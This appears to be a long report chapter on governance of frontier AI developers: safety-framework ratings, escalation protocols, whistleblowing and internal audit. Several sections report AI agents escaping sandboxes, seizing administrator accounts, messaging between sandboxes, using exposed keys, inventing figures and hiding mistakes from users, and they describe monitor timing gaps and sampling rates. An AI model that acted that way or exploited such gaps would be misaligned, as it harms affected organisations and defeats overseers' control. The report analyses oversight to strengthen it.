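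The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and covers all of OpenAI, including the company that builds the models. Zico Kolter chairs it, and the foundation has announced that Paul Christiano will join. Christiano has worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government, so he should be better able than most directors to notice a weak test. He will also be a nonvoting observer on the company's board, which gives the committee a source of information besides the chief executive. OpenAI's outside directors lacked such a source in 2022.

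The directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. They are legally responsible for overseeing models that colleagues in another company build, which will be difficult unless those colleagues tell them about failed tests. OpenAI takes important changes to its governance framework to both the Irish board and the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", but doesn't specify whether either can refuse a change.

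Under the Anthropic policy of May 2025, the Responsible Scaling Officer helps design the policy, oversees its implementation and approves relevant training and deployment decisions. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this made the officer a first-line decision-maker or a second-line challenger. The officer seems to be both, and so has more power than an adviser but also partly judges their own decisions. If the officer and the chief executive agree to proceed, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, before going ahead. That allows time for an objection, but the duty to inform the trust does not give it the right to block the decision.

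Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3 in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not meet its safety standards. Stelling and colleagues contrast its lengthy explanation of the change with unexplained changes elsewhere. It now matters more who may overrule a recommendation to pause, because an officer who wants to pause can no longer cite a firm commitment and has to persuade others instead.

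Version 2 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that might review the company's response when a model reached a warning level. Version 3 replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", so an employee can no longer use the framework to find out who should see a worrying result. The councils may well exist and work as before. The Future of Life Institute's table still lists them because it relies on the older version for this point.

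Meta and xAI have published even less about who decides. At Meta, a leadership team chooses whether to approve a release, ask for more tests or halt it, but outsiders can't tell whether the head of product is on that team. xAI argues that the benefits of a release may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. That can be true, but someone has to weigh the two, and xAI has not defined how it reaches a decision.

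Microsoft and xAI both mention risk owners, though Stelling and colleagues found Microsoft's arrangement much more explicit. Microsoft specifies which kinds of senior executives have the authority to manage risk, but it lacks a group with a clear duty to challenge those executives before they decide. OpenAI, by contrast, has advisers and a board committee but names no individual owner for a risk such as loss of control.

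### Rating the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, rated 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries, in four equally important areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the work. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another the rest, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

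No company did well. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. The governance scores were:

| Company | Governance score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% |
| G42 | 38% |
| OpenAI | 35% |
| Microsoft | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 23% |
| Amazon | 21% |
| Naver | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| Meta | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% |
| Magic | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% |

Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. They scored much lower on who checks the decision. Eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer and seven for internal audit. None scored above 50% for a central team that coordinates risk management. Microsoft scored highest for naming risk owners, with 75%, and OpenAI scored 90% for both its advisory group and its board committee.

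A company that copied the best governance rule from each of its peers would score 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem is therefore adoption, because the rules already exist and other industries have used them for years. This seems right for risk officers and audit teams, which need no new science. But Stelling and colleagues also point out that companies with less advanced models may find ambitious promises easier to publish, since they face less pressure to carry them out. For example, a rule that hardly affects G42 might delay several launches a year at OpenAI.

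SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came second on governance. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism. The ratings predate version 3 of Anthropic's framework.

Stelling and colleagues rate documents rather than conduct, which is the main limit of their work. A company with good habits scores badly if its framework is short, and a company can score well for detailed promises that it breaks. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its evaluations, although it had promised to share such results. The researchers also gave credit for having a process without being able to judge its quality, so even an audit by someone incompetent would earn credit.

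OpenAI's record in 2026 illustrates this. Its two high marks were for bodies that deal mainly with releases, so a reader could not have learned from either mark who could stop the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. AI Lab Watch rated Google DeepMind far above Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead overall, because AI Lab Watch also counted safety work outside the frameworks. The governance scores are therefore useful for finding missing promises, but they are a poor guide to which company is safest.

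### Senior managers at British banks

Britain has tested individual accountability in its banks. In 2013, after the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Since March 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has given regulators a named person to question about each important part of a bank's business.

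A senior manager at a bank needs a regulator's approval before she starts. She has a written statement of her responsibilities, and the bank keeps a responsibilities map that shows how all the managers' responsibilities fit together and who reports to whom. The map should show any responsibility that the statements leave out or give to two people.

If the bank breaks a rule in her area, a regulator can punish her if she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position to prevent or stop it. Parliament first intended to make her prove that she had taken those steps, but it dropped that requirement before it came into force, so the regulator has to prove that she hadn't. She is not automatically to blame for a bad outcome, but showing that a subordinate made the mistake is not enough to excuse her.

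In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, built and run by another company in the same banking group, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed this supplier properly, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. An AI executive who lets a contractor run a hacking test because the contractor says its network is closed would be in a similar position.

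The duty also weakens the incentive to stay ignorant. In the earlier example, an executive who asked and found a dangerous fault lost 20 units by delaying the launch, while one who did not ask bore only 10 units of the harm. Suppose an executive who failed to ask now also faces a 25% chance of a penalty worth 50 units. Her expected loss from not asking rises to 22.5 units, which is more than the 20 she would lose by asking and delaying the launch, so she should ask.

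But if she can halve the chance of a penalty by collecting reassuring memos, with almost no effort, her expected loss from not asking falls to 16.25, and she is again better off not knowing. The common complaint about the regime is that managers spend their time creating evidence of reasonable steps when they could be taking them. They may keep minutes of every conversation, ask for written confirmation of things they already know, or demand a lawyer's opinion before making an ordinary decision. In July 2025 the British government proposed reforms intended to halve the regime's burden on firms.

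The evidence that the regime helps is encouraging but weak. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated it in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. But these firms were answering their own supervisor, and there was no comparable group of British banks outside the regime. Regulators have punished few senior managers, which could mean that the threat of punishment deters misconduct or that cases are hard to prove. In one of the best-known cases, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The case shows that they will punish the head of a major bank, but it concerned his own conduct, not his supervision of others.

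AI developers could adopt the statements and the map without waiting for a law. These documents take little effort to write, and writing them would quickly show whether anyone is responsible for restarting a test. The consequences would be harder to copy, because a bank's managers answer to a regulator they cannot dismiss, while a risk owner inside an AI company would answer to executives who may have pressed her to hurry. At a minimum, the board would have to judge the chief executive's own steps and approve any change that moved a risk from one owner to another.

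A company can limit the paperwork by judging an owner on what she did, such as whether she read the original logs, paid for a second night shift or postponed a test that wasn't ready. For a hacking test, her statement could be a single page covering which runs she may approve, what evidence she must see for herself, who can stop her, and who decides when she and the chief risk officer disagree.

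## Escalation rules and protection for those who report

The manager of a hacking test can stop it only if someone tells her that it has gone wrong. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff learned that agents had got around their isolation, but more than a week later the leaders of incident response still did not know what this meant. An escalation rule requires staff to report such a problem to someone with more authority. Most of these rules deal with alerts from monitoring software, but OpenAI's employees also gave warnings, and employees can lose their jobs for doing so.

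### What a rule has to settle

A usable escalation rule settles five things before anything goes wrong:

- the trigger, which is the event that obliges someone to pass the matter on;
- the recipient;
- the deadline;
- the default, which is what happens if nobody answers in time;
- who may approve resumption.

An escalation trigger works best if the person on shift can recognise it without much interpretation. Two engineers may disagree about whether an agent "shows signs of misalignment", but will rarely disagree about whether agents in separate sandboxes have exchanged messages. If they do disagree, they should escalate the matter anyway.

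An escalation rule should direct reports to whoever holds a particular job on that shift, with a deputy, because a message to a named person fails when that person is on a plane. The rule should specify when the deadline starts and how long it is. It should also set a default action, because otherwise a running evaluation continues while everyone waits for a reply. If the rule doesn't specify who may approve a restart, the team that most wants one may go ahead by itself.

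### OpenAI's protocol after the attack

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would add a "misalignment escalation and response protocol" to its plan for safety incidents. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes the protocol, parts of which the company was still writing.

| Part of the rule | What OpenAI announced | What it had still to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Levels of severity, covering attempts to cross a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and circumvention of another company's security | Which behaviour belongs to which level |
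| Recipient | Security and research staff, with a page at any hour for the most severe alerts | Which teams must join each response |
| Deadline | A goal of 30 minutes to notify staff, then 30 minutes for them to rule out a false alarm | – |
| Default | Staff who are still in doubt pause the activity | How to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page |
| Resumption | A promise to "clarify decision rights", including for "approving restoration" | Who holds those rights |

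The triggers are well chosen. On 27 June the responders saw unauthorised coordination between agents, which the new protocol would have required them to escalate. The people who receive a page may also end the experiment themselves, so they have a decision right, not just an advisory role.

The deadlines run from when a monitor detects something, so they exclude the time before detection. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* reports that OpenAI is moving towards checking its most advanced training runs at least every 30 minutes. An agent that misbehaves just after one check could therefore have 30 minutes until the next, 30 more until someone is told and another 30 while that person investigates. On 26 June agents needed only 22 minutes to obtain administrator access to the software server and create two administrator accounts for themselves.

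An automatic pause would remove most of the human part of this delay. OpenAI recommended one in reinforcement learning guidelines published on 29 September, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. An alert would reach an on-call person, and the affected run would pause before it did harm. The guidelines also recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them, so that investigators can trust the record.

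In November the company announced the Control Room, a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job gets an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with the Control Room that the job still has permission. A monitor can withdraw that permission directly. If the Control Room fails, every request is refused, which is a sensible default for a safety system. Any job that uses agents also needs an approved safety case, a written argument with evidence that the work is safe enough.

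Cutting off the model does not stop everything it started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying research program may keep running without the model. A script that an agent had already left on another company's server would also keep running.

The protocol is still vaguest about who can approve a restart. After the September halt, training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. That was a clear condition for resuming, but the article does not identify who decided the company had met it.

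### How OpenAI tested its own alarm

OpenAI has offered two pieces of evidence, both self-reported, that the new monitoring works: its October replay of the Hugging Face incident and the real escape in September that a monitor flagged within 15 minutes.

The replay tested whether the software would raise an alert. But software also raised an alert on 27 June, and the people who investigated it let the run continue. To test how people respond to alerts, OpenAI could mix recorded alerts from July with ordinary false alarms, send them during a normal shift to responders who do not know the case, and count how many pause the run.

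The September case is better evidence because nobody had prepared for it. Business Today gives the times of the alert and the first human review but not the time the run stopped, so the length of the whole response is unclear. The case is also only one success, and the company's account would not include an escape that the monitors missed unless someone found it another way.

OpenAI now also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape their sandboxes, reach the internet and contact agents they should not be able to contact. This is a harder test than a replay, since the models can look for routes nobody has seen before. The results would be more useful to outsiders if OpenAI published how often the attempts succeeded and how often the monitors detected them. CIOL reports that the company has given no figures for false alerts or how often the Control Room has stopped a job.

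### What false alarms do to the person on call

False alarms matter because serious cases are rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs a day, of which 10 are serious. Its monitor detects 90% of the serious runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so it raises 9 real alerts and about 100 false ones. Only about 1 alert in 12 is real, even though the monitor sounds very accurate.

The false-alarm rate largely determines how much work the responders have. The last column assumes that each alert takes 30 minutes to check.

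| False-alarm rate | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Hours of checking a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19 | about 1 in 2 | 9 |
| 1% | 109 | 1 in 12 | 54 |
| 5% | 509 | 1 in 57 | 254 |

At a rate of 1%, the company needs at least three people checking alerts at all times, and more when alerts arrive together. A responder who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 11 times out of 12 and would finish sooner.

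People adjust to odds like these. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton interrupted volunteers with alarms during a demanding task. Most volunteers responded to roughly the proportion of alarms that were real. An engineer should do better because she can also read the logs. But if she properly investigates only 1 alert in 12, chosen at random, she will find on average fewer than one of the day's nine real cases.

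OpenAI's pause rule helps because it stops a flagged run unless staff can clear it within half an hour, so nobody has to prove the run is dangerous first. If staff can clear 80% of the 100 daily false alarms in that time, the rule pauses about 20 harmless runs a day along with the 9 serious ones. Pausing all 109 flagged runs automatically would still interrupt only about 1% of the day's work, and staff could then check them without a deadline.

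If the 10,000 are instead agents within one large training run, pausing the whole run at every alert would stop it more than 100 times a day. The company would do better to pause the agent that set off the alert first, and stop the run only for a severe trigger, such as agents communicating between sandboxes. That trigger would have justified stopping everything in July, because several hundred agents were taking part.

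A second monitor can also reduce the load by checking what the first one flags. If it keeps 90% of the real alerts and discards 95% of the false ones, people see about 13 alerts a day, of which 8 are real, and can read them all properly. But the company then misses about two serious runs a day instead of one.

OpenAI's system has several such stages. Simple detectors screen a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer reads its recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent reconstructs what happened before a person has to decide. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI also reviews a random 5% of the activity that the detectors clear. In the example, a run the detectors missed would have only a 1 in 20 chance of being selected, so the sample is mainly useful for estimating how much they miss. The most advanced training runs go straight to the AI reviewer.

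An earlier OpenAI monitor seems to have produced few alerts. According to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026), the monitor examined tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. That is about seven a day, many of them caused by testers deliberately provoking the agents. Responders could easily handle that many, but a monitor that misses a lot would also produce few alerts.

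### Two emails that changed nothing

Some months before the attack on Hugging Face, the two OpenAI employees who worried about poor monitoring emailed executives about tests of the newest models. The New York Times saw the messages. According to its article *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman), the executives wanted the tests done quickly so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures.

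Staff had raised similar worries for years. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some were concerned about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in 2022.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but acknowledged that it needs to move faster, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated copy of the article. His answer does not really address the complaint, because the two employees had reached the executives without a special channel and the executives had said no.

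The executives may have had reasons that the emails do not show. Companies receive many warnings, and journalists tend to hear about the ones that came true. If staff sent 200 security warnings that year and executives rejected 150, a few of the 150 would probably look right in hindsight. Still, this warning was specific, and OpenAI has since expanded monitoring of the kind of work that worried the employees.

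An email to an executive usually has no deadline and triggers no action if she doesn't respond, so the tests go on. A company could treat an employee's written warning more like a severe alert and require the executive to answer in writing within, say, five working days. If she rejected the warning, a copy of the exchange would go automatically to the board's safety committee. She could still decide to carry on, but she would know that the directors could read her reasons.

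It would also help if the executive who answered was not the one responsible for the schedule. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved. A president has good reason to care about release dates, so the security officer seems better placed to answer a warning about monitoring, as long as the president cannot simply overrule him.

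### The dismissal of three researchers

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that all three had publicly criticised the direction of AI development or of OpenAI.

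OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The researchers describe different conversations:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. It gave him no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.
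- Balesni said that OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.
- Wang said that OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email inbox. The company had given her that access for recruiting, she said, and the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

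On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's leadership, including the board and its Safety and Security Committee. They wrote that they had acted in good faith and within the company's norms, and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also said they had discussed their outside contacts with directors and senior executives. They asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, to honour its promise to bring in outside assessors, and to let safety staff talk openly with other experts.

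OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to a full copy of their statement in Financial Express. They did not describe the breach. They agreed with the letter that the whole industry should commit to keeping models monitorable, and said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

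Both sides could be partly right. Employees who raise safety concerns can also break rules about confidential information, and a company may have good legal reasons not to publish what they did. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI did not tell him what he had done either, so he could not answer the charge. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Mowshowitz reports that most people outside OpenAI who commented believed the researchers, which is evidence of the company's reputation but not of what happened.

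Someone with access to the records could settle much of this. They could check IT requests to see whether Wang had asked for her access to be removed before she opened the email, and compare Korbak's messages to METR with the rules in force when he sent them. The timing of his messages matters because, according to the researchers, the company was still developing some of its policies during the investigation.

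The firings affect other employees in the same way regardless of who is right. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the researchers worry their colleagues no longer know what they are allowed to do. An engineer who sees the company dismiss its main contact with METR, without learning why, may avoid METR herself. She would also be less likely to mention a mistake like Wang's, although a company that wants to protect its secrets needs to hear about such mistakes quickly.

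Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to withdraw from METR. That has not happened so far. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

A company could have its board's safety committee review any proposed dismissal of someone who has recently raised a safety concern. The company would give the employee its reasons in writing and let her reply, and it could suspend her access to sensitive systems during the review. An employee in trouble could invent a concern to protect herself, so the rule could cover only concerns that she recorded before the company began investigating her.

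### What whistleblower law covers

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some people who report AI risks. It covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An alignment researcher probably qualifies, but a contractor or a product designer who notices something dangerous probably does not.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, an employee who sees the company skip a test promised in its framework may be able to report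 that under the second ground without showing a catastrophic risk.

An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that her report probably contributed to it. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. This standard is demanding and would favour an employee who was dismissed without a written explanation.

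However, the law protects reports only if they go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. METR is none of these, so if OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for what he told METR, these clauses might not help him, even though talking to METR was his job. The law would more easily protect his warnings to his own managers, if they met one of the two grounds.

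Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who reported a problem monthly updates on its response, and must tell officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused in a report is not entitled to see it. This process would have helped the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives, because the directors would also have heard about the warning. But the directors could have waited up to three months to hear it, which is a long time when tests are already running.

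The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. The company has seven days to acknowledge a report and normally three months to say what it has done. The directive also protects people who go to the press if they have reported the matter to the authorities without result or if the public faces an imminent danger. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It covers only breaches of law, so a danger that no rule forbids may fall outside it. A researcher in San Francisco probably cannot rely on it.

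### Manager, executive, board or outsider

An employee who wants to raise a warning has to choose whom to tell, and the person best able to understand it often has the most reason to ignore it.

| Recipient | Advantage | Drawback | Do SB 53's clauses cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Knows the work and can act the same day | May be responsible for the deadline, or soften the warning before passing it on | Yes |
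| An executive above the manager | Can overrule the manager | May have set the deadline | Yes |
| A director | Can overrule the chief executive | Meets rarely and may need help to judge the evidence | Probably |
| A public authority | Does not depend on the company | May be slow and lack technical staff | Yes, for the attorney general or a federal authority |
| An outside evaluator or a journalist | Has expertise, or can tell the public | May expose secrets, and the employee risks dismissal | No |

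Telling the manager first is reasonable for most problems, since most managers are honest and many worries turn out to be misunderstandings. But people often don't tell even their manager. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Many feared that colleagues would see them as troublemakers, or thought that speaking up would make no difference.

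Employees can bypass executives by going to the board, but the executives may resent it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, has said that the company warned him for sharing a memo about weak security with directors and later cited the memo as a reason for dismissing him. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. Whichever account is right, employees should not have to guess whether they may write to a director. The company can tell them in writing that they may, and give them an address whose messages executives cannot read.

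Directors also need a way to check the reports they receive. OpenAI's outside directors acted on Sutskever's memo in 2023 without a full inquiry, and lost the staff's confidence within days. An internal audit team or an outside examiner could test claims for them.

In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies for an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They accepted that staff should protect trade secrets, but asked companies not to punish people who spoke publicly after other channels had failed. Trying other channels first makes sense when there is time, but if a model is breaking into a hospital's systems, an employee should be able to warn the hospital immediately.

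Some evidence suggests that internal reporting channels are worth having. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied reports from about a thousand American companies and found that those with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. Well-run companies may encourage more reporting, so the reports did not necessarily cause the difference. Still, the finding suggests that an AI company should worry if its reporting channel receives no reports.

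### Telling the people outside

Once the company knows about an incident, it still has to tell the people affected. According to IBTimes UK, California says in its complaint that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. OpenAI discovered the access to a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in August and gave notice in September.

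This delay had two parts with different causes. Until August, nobody at OpenAI knew, so nobody could have warned the portal's operators. Better monitoring would have shortened that part. After the discovery, the company knew enough to warn them. It may have needed time to find out which data the models had seen, but the operators could have begun checking their logs and changing passwords before it had finished.

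OpenAI can do this quickly, since it contacted Hugging Face the same day it found the stolen credentials. Hugging Face already knew it had been attacked, but the operators of a portal may not know until the developer tells them.

AI law may not have required quick disclosure in the Medicare case. SB 53's general 15-day deadline applies to critical safety incidents, and loss of control over a model qualifies as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. Data breach laws may set their own deadlines. A company should therefore have a separate rule for telling victims, with a deadline of perhaps 24 hours from the first credible evidence. It can send regulators a fuller report later, and inform the public later still if early publication would help other attackers.

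On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment to the public, with six examples. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, researchers report what they find to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI said it would now publish reports sooner, even before fixing the behaviour. The reports will cover what happened, any harm, how staff discovered it, what they investigated and which questions remain open.

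Financial Express gives the date on which OpenAI discovered each example, which makes it possible to work out the delays.

| Discovered in 2026 | What the models did | Days until 16 September |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Shared files through public websites | 153 |
| 25 May | Used an exposed password-like key without permission, then invented figures | 114 |
| 25 May | Uploaded a file to the internet in order to cite it | 114 |
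| 25 May | Exchanged messages through the internal software server | 114 |
| 9 July | Added instructions to summaries to hide mistakes from users | 69 |
| 9 August | Added unrelated instructions to summaries | 38 |

The delays get shorter down the table only because OpenAI published all six examples on the same day. It had already described the messages on the software server in its August report, so the public learned of that example after about three months. The upload may have taken even longer to come to light, since The Indian Express describes what appears to be the same case and dates it to October 2025, seven months before anyone discovered it.

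Three of the examples were discovered on the same day, 25 May, so whoever found the agents' message board may have been searching training records more widely. If so, that person would have known about several kinds of misbehaviour six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Under the new framework, they would know whom to tell. The next step would depend on the senior leaders, who have no fixed criteria yet for deciding what to disclose. OpenAI says it plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

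Until it does, the leaders could list every report they decide not to investigate or publish, with a sentence explaining why, and let the board's safety committee read the list. They would also need a deadline for each decision, since a report left undecided would never appear on the list.

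## Internal audit and outside examiners

A board committee can read a list of the reports that executives chose not to investigate, but it can't tell from the list whether any are missing. Directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they supervise. In most listed companies, internal auditors check that information for them.

### What internal auditors do for a board

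Internal audit is a company unit that evaluates how well the company manages its risks and reports the results to the board, usually to its audit committee. People also use the term loosely for any check a company carries out on itself. A research team that tests its own company's model does an internal audit in this loose sense, but it isn't an internal audit unit if it answers to the head of research.

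In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) compares the head of internal audit with the chief risk officer. The risk officer tells the board how large the company's risks are, and the head of audit tells the board how far it can trust the risk officer. For example, if the risk officer reports that a model is unlikely to escape from its sandbox, the auditors might find that the tests behind this report covered only single agents, not several hundred working together.

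Auditors who reported to the chief executive could not do their job well, because she could soften a finding about her own decisions before the directors saw it, or cut the audit team's budget if it embarrassed her. The board can replace executives, so it can protect the auditors.

### Schuett's argument

Schuett's case for internal audit at AI developers rests on five premises:

1. Nobody yet knows how to assess the risks of frontier AI reliably, so some of a developer's methods will be flawed.
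2. The people who use these methods have reasons to overlook the flaws.
3. The board is responsible for overseeing risk but hears about it mainly from executives.
4. Developers have nobody whose job is to look for such flaws and tell the board.
5. Internal auditors could do this job, and its drawbacks do not outweigh its benefits.

The first two premises are the strongest. A company may never test for some abilities, and a model's behaviour in a test may not match its behaviour in use. The people who build a model often test it themselves, and a future model might hide what it can do. Auditors could compare the company's tests with those of other developers and challenge convenient interpretations when staff discuss the results. They could also check whether the company keeps the promises in its safety framework, because if the framework requires a pause when safeguards are inadequate, everyone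 working on a launch has a reason to overrate the safeguards.

One of OpenAI's outside directors learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, which supports the third premise. Schuett mentions the board's 2023 dismissal of Altman but admits it is hard to tell what, if anything, internal auditors would have changed.

He based the fourth premise on public information and acknowledged that developers might have such a unit under another name. Stelling and colleagues' ratings suggest that the premise was still broadly right in December 2025.

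The fifth premise depends on evidence from other industries. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to better financial performance, stronger controls, less fraud and a fall in perceived risk. One study found that audits of computer systems can improve information security. But well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, and a fall in perceived risk may only mean that managers feel safer. Most of these studies also measure harm to the company itself. Catastrophes are too rare for researchers to count the way they count fraud. If internal audit cut a developer's yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, ten developers would together have an average of one catastrophe in ten years instead of two, and researchers could not distinguish that difference from luck.

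Schuett expects auditors to delay releases. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before its release, and he thinks auditors would have found flaws that would have taken weeks or months more to fix. He argues that such a delay can also benefit the company, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is a loose comparison, since risk auditors might never have looked at the demonstration.

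He also suggests that employees could take warnings to the auditors, who are independent of management but still inside the company, so secrets are less likely to leak. This might have a legal advantage in California, because SB 53 probably protects a report to an internal auditor but not one to METR.

### Auditing the model, the systems or the governance

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, wrote partly to help companies fill the assurance role in the EU's code. They distinguish three things that auditors can examine:

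- **The model.** Do the company's tests show what the model can really do, and do the filters block harmful answers?
- **The surrounding systems.** Do access controls, logs, monitors and incident response work in practice?
- **The governance.** Do the right people make each decision, with the right information, and does the board hear about it?

Gomez and colleagues rate model audits as the most expensive, the most disruptive to releases and the quickest to go out of date. An audit of a filter requires scarce specialists and repeated tests, and someone may find a way around the filter the following week. Audits of the surrounding systems fall in the middle, because ordinary computer auditors already have much of the knowledge they need. Governance audits are cheapest because auditors mainly read documents, interview staff and walk through procedures. Gomez and colleagues expect the findings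 of governance audits to last longest, because companies change their models far more often than they change who may approve a release.

These ratings are judgements, and the claim about ageing is doubtful for AI developers. OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in July 2026 and again in August, so an auditor who mapped the company's decision rights in June would have had to map them again by September. Governance audits are still cheaper, but a developer that reorganises this often should probably repeat them after each reorganisation instead of waiting for the end of the year.

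Governance audits can also miss failures that do not appear in documents. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures, but in 2017 hackers exploited a known software flaw that it had not fixed. An auditor who checked only the documents could have approved them. A company's rules may also allow the engineer on shift to stop a run even though she lacks the password she needs to do it. Audits of models and systems can miss failures of governance, because a filter can work perfectly on a model that nobody had the authority to release.

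### Who does the work, and how often

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or do both. Internal auditors know the organisation and can work inside its security systems, but outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. An outside firm can start quickly and may seem more independent, but it has to learn how the company works and needs access to its secrets. It also has a conflict of interest if it sells the company other services.

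Gomez and colleagues favour a combination in which a permanent head of audit brings in specialists. The head can keep the most sensitive material to herself and give the specialists only what they need. A company can also change the arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo used only outside auditors in 2018 but had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

Few people know both AI and auditing, so Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. AI can help read records, but it is not yet a good substitute for people. The METR and Redwood researchers who examined OpenAI's agents had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"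 doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

In other industries, auditors typically examine high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would come out between annual audits. They suggest more frequent audits for areas that change quickly or have had an incident, but warn that each audit takes safety and engineering staff away from their work.

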